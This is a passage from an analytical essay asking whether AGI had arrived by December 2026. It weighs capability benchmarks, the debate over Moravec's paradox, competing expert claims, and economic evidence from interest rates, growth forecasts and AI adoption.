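But METR measures hours of work, not how long a job takes on the calendar. Organising a bathroom renovation might take ten hours of work spread over two months. Most of the difficulty is remembering what the plasterer promised, noticing that the tiles haven't come, and deciding whether to complain. A model could do well on METR's tasks and still be poor at this. There is just as little evidence on whether AI can learn a job, because Astra has mostly shown that it can learn short games.

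### Data, checking and the choice of examples

Language models did not learn skills in the order the evolutionary explanation suggests. In 2023, GPT-4 could write fluent essays but was poor at geometry and calculus. Most people also learn to talk long before they learn calculus, and some never learn calculus at all. Models became exceptional at mathematics only after companies began training them heavily on problems with checkable answers.

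The supply of data explains this better, because the internet contains an enormous amount of writing but very few records of what a hand feels as it picks up a wet glass. If data is the obstacle, robots should improve quickly once companies have collected enough of it, while on Moravec's account physical skills should stay difficult for them for much longer. Driving gives some support to both explanations. Companies did automate it with a huge amount of data, but doing so took many years and a lot of money.

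AI's abilities also depend on whether answers can be checked, which explains why it has advanced further in mathematics than in other mental work. Evolution doesn't explain this gap well, since running an office is no older a skill than algebra.

The paradox may also come from the examples people choose. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested it, and that it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for machines, with 25 tasks in each of the four combinations of easy and hard. Researchers ignore the 25 that are easy for both because they are boring, and the 25 that are hard for both because they look hopeless. Every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa, so the paradox seems to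 hold without exception even though the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated across all 100 tasks.

Both neglected groups of tasks exist. Recognising speech is now easy for both people and machines, and inventing a new training method for AI is hard for both, as Epoch AI found when it set models that task. To test the pattern fairly, researchers would pick tasks at random, rate how hard people find them, and then try them on a model. If the pattern still held, Narayanan would have to concede a good deal.

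### Ten abilities, scored

The nearest thing to such a test is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The choice of tasks was therefore not random, but it was not made to suit machines either.

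| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information during a task | 2 | 4 |
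| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it learns from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for the first three abilities, which people mostly acquire through schooling, and 28 of the 70 points for the rest. This gap resembles Moravec's paradox, but the details fit less well. GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech, which people learn to do without schooling. GPT-4 scored zero for sight and hearing because the version tested could not take in images or sound, so those scores reflect what OpenAI had chosen to build as much as how hard the abilities are.

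In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models. Later models would surely score higher, but perhaps by less than expected. The mathematics score was already at its maximum in 2025, so proving the Riemann hypothesis adds nothing to the total. If Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games earned it full marks for on-the-spot reasoning, it would score three points more than GPT-5 in that category. Most of the 43 points GPT-5 missed were for memory, speed and perception.

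The total can also mislead. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging because it lets strengths hide weaknesses, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 then gets 0% because its score for memory storage is zero. A single point there would lift it to 49%, while the ordinary total would rise only from 57 to 58. Neither number is a good measure of how close GPT-5 was to AGI, and the ten separate scores are more useful.

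Hendrycks and colleagues are also wary of workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a model with a very long context window can seem to have a lasting memory. They think this workaround is expensive and will fail when a job needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. An agent that kept up with a human colleague for several months using only notes and long context would show that they were wrong.

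### The case that AGI is here

The most careful case that large language models already have general intelligence comes from Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, who made it in *Nature* in February 2026. Johnson, writing for the university, explains their reasoning.

Chen and colleagues take general intelligence to mean breadth across many fields and real competence within them. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either. It also doesn't require a human kind of mind, or a body that moves, since Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating through a speech synthesiser. They don't think models' fabrications rule it out either, since people have false memories. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

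They use three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy. In one test, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual human. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal mathematics and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They placed the leading models at the second level, but after the Riemann proof it is reasonable to place them at the third, at least in mathematics.

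This argument answers unfair standards well, but it is weak against problems that ordinary people can solve and models can't. An example appeared within weeks, when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026 with games that people could work out for themselves and the leading models scored below 1%, as Harvey (2026) reported in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. Anyone who said in February that models could handle the unfamiliar as well as an ordinary person was claiming too much. By September Astra had nearly finished the test, so critics could no longer use it as an example.

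A few days after Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). His claim carries less weight because it doubled as an advertisement. His post cited rapid progress and the Nvidia hardware that trained Astra, according to Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'*. It was also his second such announcement of the year. The first, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, relied on the popularity of AI agents, which is evidence of demand rather than of general intelligence.

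### The case that it is not

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to the *Nature* article by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that the article confuses high scores with flexible competence in the real world. It describes an experiment in which models and people judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently. Similar answers can therefore come from quite different ways of judging, and the difference may only show up when conditions change.

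Part of their case is now badly out of date. They wrote that AI had solved only isolated problems in mathematics, some obscure, mostly by searching through and recombining known techniques. That description partly fits the quasi-Riemann proof, in which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating recognised many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. Keating's first impression was that the proof of the full hypothesis works very differently. And solving a 167-year-old problem by recombining known ideas is hardly a sign of limited intelligence.

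Their other complaints have held up better. They say that models lack lasting goals of their own and depend on people to set tasks and correct mistakes. Alpöge did set the direction for Claude, though less and less as the work went on. An agent that ran part of a business for a year, through changes nobody had prepared it for and with no more supervision than an employee gets, would answer most of these complaints. It might not satisfy them, because they also argue that behaviour alone gives no insight into whether a system has real judgement. If they mean that strictly, no achievement could count as evidence of AGI, and they would have to say what evidence they hope to find inside the model instead.

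When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard for AGI when Astra succeeded. It is now considering tests of open-ended invention and of AI that improves itself.

Much of the disagreement is about which people AI has to match. Chen and colleagues compare a model with an individual, who is bad at most jobs. Todd compares it with whoever a company would hire for each job, and says that AGI had not arrived in early 2026 by the four most prominent definitions. Some people argue that the raw intelligence already exists and only needs better software around it. Todd replies that some of the gaps are in basic skills, and that AGI won't have arrived until that software exists.

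Today's models may be somewhat like a person with severe amnesia, who can be highly intelligent and still be unable to hold an office job. There is a good case that they have general intelligence in Chen's sense, but the evidence doesn't show that they can match capable people across nearly all mental work, which is what most AGI forecasts are about. By that definition, AGI had not arrived by December 2026.

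### Why there may be no clear moment

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no signal will make everyone aware that AGI is close. He starts with a 1960s experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the people who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two actors in the room ignored it. A fire alarm helps because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

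Yudkowsky thinks there will be no clear warning that AGI is close, because each advance looks impressive to some experts and unimportant to others until very late. Even the people doing the work can be wrong about how close they are. Wilbur Wright reportedly said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but he was flying two years later.

The essay also describes a conference where Yudkowsky asked a panel for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. One answer was unloading a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. Another was scoring 80–90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, but language models reached about 90% in 2019. The dishwasher was the safer prediction, as Moravec would have expected.

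Yudkowsky would be wrong if some result short of AGI persuaded most experts that it was imminent. The autumn of 2026 has been a fair test so far. Shane Legg, Dwarkesh Patel and the AI Futures Project all moved their forecasts earlier. But in Cybernews' October poll of researchers, fewer than half thought AGI already existed or would within two years. That poll came before the Riemann proof, so opinion may have converged since. Premature announcements make agreement harder, because people who have heard twice in one year that AGI has arrived have less reason to take a third announcement seriously.

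Yudkowsky fears that people will miss the moment AGI arrives and suffer for it, but Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is no such moment. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no level of ability will make AI suddenly transform the world. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test left no doubt that it worked. AI's effects depend on people putting it to use, which takes a long time, so nobody can tell from looking at a new model that it has crossed an important line.

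An intelligence explosion would refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because one ability, doing AI research without people, would change everything else within a few years. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is weak evidence against them, because the company still relies on its human researchers. Even an explosion might not give the public a clear date for AGI's arrival. It would probably begin with an unreleased model, and outsiders would learn of it from whatever the company chose to publish.

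## If AGI is close, why does the economy look ordinary?

The US economy has grown by about 2.4% a year over the past five years, an unremarkable rate. If AI were about to take over most mental work, we might expect to see signs of it in growth, or at least in financial markets, where investors lose money by misjudging the future.

### What AGI should do to interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the best-known argument from markets, which is based on the real interest rate, or what a lender earns after inflation. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now. If enough people expect either, less money is available to lend, and borrowers have to pay more interest. Real rates should therefore rise if people expect AI to bring great wealth or to kill everyone. Share prices are a worse guide, because extinction would make shares worthless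 and higher interest rates can lower share prices even if AI goes well.

The standard formula is:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth, ρ is impatience (including the chance of dying before spending the money), and σ is how strongly people prefer steady spending over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, a common benchmark for an AI-driven growth explosion, gives 31%.

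Because such growth is uncertain, Chow and colleagues also calculated the 30-year rate for various probabilities of transformative AI. They assumed that transformative AI would have an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year and a 15% chance of causing extinction.

| What investors believe about transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
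| 45% chance by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

The US 30-year real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, below the 2.8% that one model gives for a world with no chance of transformative AI. The researchers who built the model concluded that markets were firmly rejecting the idea that such AI would arrive within ten years.

### What rates have done since

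Real interest rates have risen a good deal. In August 2026 the US government sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest for that term since 2001 (Enna, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). By 23 November the yield was 3.19%, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026).

That is about 1.6 points higher than at the end of 2022. If AI were the only cause, the table would imply that investors see a 20% to 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But government debt and inflation worries have also pushed rates up. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) notes that government borrowing costs are rising across most of the G7. Yardeni Research says retiring baby boomers and tighter immigration policies have reduced savings, according to Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni Says AI Buildout Is Adding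 To Inflation Pressure*.

The bank ING attributes about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term US yields to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to hopes of higher growth, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. Most of the rest of AI's effect comes from technology companies borrowing to build data centres, which raises rates whether or not anyone expects AGI. If the same shares applied to the whole 1.6 points, growth hopes would account for about 0.2 points, less than half of what the model predicts for a 10% chance by 2043.

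So bond investors still don't expect explosive growth soon, but interest rates are much weaker evidence about whether they expect anything milder. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin thought that rates ruled out 30% growth on a short horizon but that 5% growth would be hard to detect in them.

### Could bond investors be wrong?

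Bond prices reflect what investors believe, and most investors may not have thought hard about AGI. Even forecasters who study AI underestimated how fast its revenue would grow. Chow and colleagues reply that better-informed investors can bet against government bonds, and that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of US Treasuries by about $2 trillion.

The bet is less attractive than that figure makes it look, because it pays only if other investors change their minds in time. Someone who expects a catastrophe in 2029 gains nothing if markets stay calm until it happens, and someone who expects AI to make everybody rich has less use for the winnings. Rates could also fall for years first, and an investor who had borrowed to make the bet might have to abandon it.

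Another objection is that only a few people may gain from AI, so everyone else will keep saving. Chow and colleagues answer that rich people's savings matter most for asset prices, and that growth of 30% would have to benefit the whole economy. Narrow gains could even raise interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world where a household's wealth determines how much AI labour it controls. In the model, competition for wealth pushes one-year interest rates to 10–16% before the AI arrives.

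Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "growth" can also mean better things to buy rather than more of the same things. If a dollar will buy a cure for dementia in 2045, people have a reason to save it. They may also save more if they fear losing their jobs to AI but expect to survive. According to Yardeni's *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (2026), an AI scare helped lower the 10-year Treasury yield by 0.09 percentage points on 15 October 2026, despite two reports of higher inflation than expected.

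Yields have also tended to fall when companies release new models. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, found that Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around major releases by five AI companies in 2023 and 2024, and that the falls lasted at least 15 trading days. By the interest-rate argument, the new models made investors expect less growth, a lower chance of extinction or extreme abundance, or both.

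Howard Kung, James Paron and Hanno Lustig doubt this interpretation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. In Lustig's alternative, as Blockworks explains it, each extra dollar of tax revenue from growth raises US government spending by only about eight cents, so faster growth would greatly improve the public finances and make Treasuries safer. Investors who expected more growth would therefore accept lower yields. Andrews and Farboodi found similar falls in corporate bond yields, which the theory explains less directly, though companies' borrowing costs usually follow the government's. Yields are a poor way to predict when AGI will arrive if economists can't agree on whether good news about AI should raise or lower them.

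### Economists expect capable AI and ordinary growth

The interest-rate argument also assumes that transformative AI would cause explosive growth, and most economists don't expect that even from very capable AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast the US economy twice, first without assuming any particular rate of AI progress and then assuming "rapid" progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

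The table gives each group's median forecast for average yearly growth in US output.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

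The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, and a 47% chance to a "moderate" one in which AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days. They expected rapid progress to have a bigger effect on work than on growth. In the rapid scenario, they thought the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about 10 million lost jobs.

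An extra percentage point of annual growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050, but it is far below growth of 30% a year. With σ at 1, an increase in growth from 2.5% to 3.5% would raise the real interest rate by only one percentage point, which inflation or government debt could easily hide. If bond investors think like these economists, they could be confident that AGI will arrive by 2030 and still accept today's rates.

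Disagreement about how fast AI will improve accounts for only 5.2% of the variation in economists' forecasts, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Most of the disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy. An economist who forecasts ordinary growth may therefore still expect AGI soon.

The economists may still be underestimating the effects. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly. That argument is stronger for 2030 than for 2050, two decades after the AI in the scenario exists. They also pointed to shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects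 of AI*. That record is a reasonable starting point, but it comes entirely from countries without machines that could do most of their work. The economists were also unsure of their forecasts, and their typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7% if AI progress is rapid.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who deny that AGI is a milestone, made the fullest case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the economy over decades, at a speed set by people and institutions. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

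"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from their slower adoption by people and organisations. A better model speeds up only the first step. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system still has to test it on its own patients, connect it to its records, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factories likewise gained little from electricity at first, because owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners rearranged their factories around many small motors.

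In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. For comparison, he thinks personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster than the PC did.

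AI could also do much of the work of adoption. A company that bought computers in the 1980s had to hire people who understood them, whereas AGI could connect itself to the company's systems and train the staff. This is the best objection to comparisons with electricity. The objection is weaker when the obstacle is a law or a professional licence, but Alexander points out that regulation has delayed even Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years, and many office jobs need no government approval.

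### What has changed so far

AI companies' revenue is growing far faster than the economy, but from a small base. The leading companies bring in $100 billion or so a year, only about 0.3% of US output. Two more years of growth at the recent rate would raise their revenue to about a tenth of US output. Some of that revenue would replace other spending, but AI's effect would still be very hard to miss in the economic growth figures. Revenue should therefore give an earlier sign of change than economic growth does.

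Revenue may also understate how useful AI is. In *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (Krugman, 2026), the economist Jason Furman points out that customers can easily switch between chatbots. The resulting competition could keep prices low. If a $20 subscription replaces $500 of legal advice, customers are better off even though they spend less.

Yearly capital spending by the five biggest investors in data centres is on course to rise from $200 billion in 2024 to nearly $1 trillion by 2027, close to a fifth of all private investment in the US. Yet according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of output since 2018, partly because people are building fewer homes.

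The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers, and in an August 2026 paper they put the gap at 19%. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study that found similar declines among young workers, but the declines weren't linked to whether employers had adopted AI, which suggests something else may be responsible, at least in Denmark. Another study found that employment in exposed US industries had lagged since late 2022 but that wages there had not fallen.

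Observer reports that unemployment among recent US graduates was 5.7% at the end of 2025, compared with 4.4% overall. Companies can stop hiring beginners more easily than they can replace experienced staff, so any effect of AI would probably appear first among young workers. But a weak job market also hurts beginners first. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would still be a long way from replacing most office workers.

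### Does the value come from research or from everyone's work?

Runaway AI research could produce AGI while most offices still worked as they do now. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued against expecting this, because they think most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work rather than research. The US spends about 3.5% of its output on research and development, while pay for all kinds of work makes up more than half of output. Research also depends on people who build equipment, run trials and manufacture the results. An AI that could replace everyone involved could do many other jobs too.

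If they are right, AI should visibly transform many industries before or alongside any explosion in science, and today's ordinary growth is evidence that such an explosion is still some way off. Their argument is strong for medicine or engineering, where progress depends heavily on the speed of work in laboratories and factories, but weaker for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers. A company can use AI to build better AI before AI has much economic value elsewhere. It still needs money for chips, but so far most of that money has come from investors and the companies' other businesses rather than from AI's effect on the economy.

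### Why a gradual takeoff means earlier change

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes average growth of 19% a year, whereas world output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double.

Christiano used "slow takeoff" to predict that AI will matter more in the near term, though people often hear it as a prediction that AI will matter less. Before anyone builds AI that can double economic output in a year, someone will probably build a weaker version that can double it in four, and people will use it. So for any given date of the one-year doubling, the world changes sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, where the economy looks normal until shortly before the most powerful systems arrive.

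The absence of 19% growth today doesn't rule out a slow takeoff in the next few years. Suppose growth is 3% in 2027, 6% in 2028, 20% in 2029 and 53% in 2030. Output doubles over those four years, so a one-year doubling in 2031 would count as a slow takeoff. Yet growth would look ordinary in 2027 and only somewhat strong in 2028. Under Christiano's definition, a slow takeoff always gives some warning in the growth figures, but perhaps only two years.

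Slow adoption could remove even that warning. Alexander's median estimates are that AI will take four years to go from doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs to surpassing the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, but ten years to take over half of knowledge work. Each generation of AI might then be obsolete before most companies had learned to use it. In that case, takeoff could be fast by Christiano's definition even though AI's abilities had improved gradually.

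### How much does ordinary growth count against AGI?

Large productivity gains in one kind of work raise total output surprisingly little. Suppose AI doubles productivity in work that makes up 10% of the economy. The same output then takes 5% less labour, and if those workers move to equally useful jobs, total output rises by about 5%. Spread over ten years, that adds about half a percentage point to yearly growth. Some of AI's most impressive work adds even less. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would have almost no effect on output.

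We can also use Alexander's estimates to gauge roughly how much the lack of change should affect our beliefs. Suppose we give even odds that an AI capable of 90% of knowledge-work jobs has existed for the past three years. If it has, there is a 75% chance that it still does less than half of that work. If it hasn't, AI almost certainly does less than half. Seeing people still do most knowledge work should therefore lower the probability from 50% to about 43%. Even if the period were ten years, the probability would fall only to 33%.

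Those numbers understate the evidence somewhat, because AI could do far less than half of knowledge work and still change the economy a lot. A company whose system could do almost any office job would probably earn a lot from it within a year or two, even if most employers were slow to buy it. A long stall in AI revenue would therefore be better evidence against AGI than ordinary economic growth is, as long as companies were free to sell their best models and had enough chips to run them.
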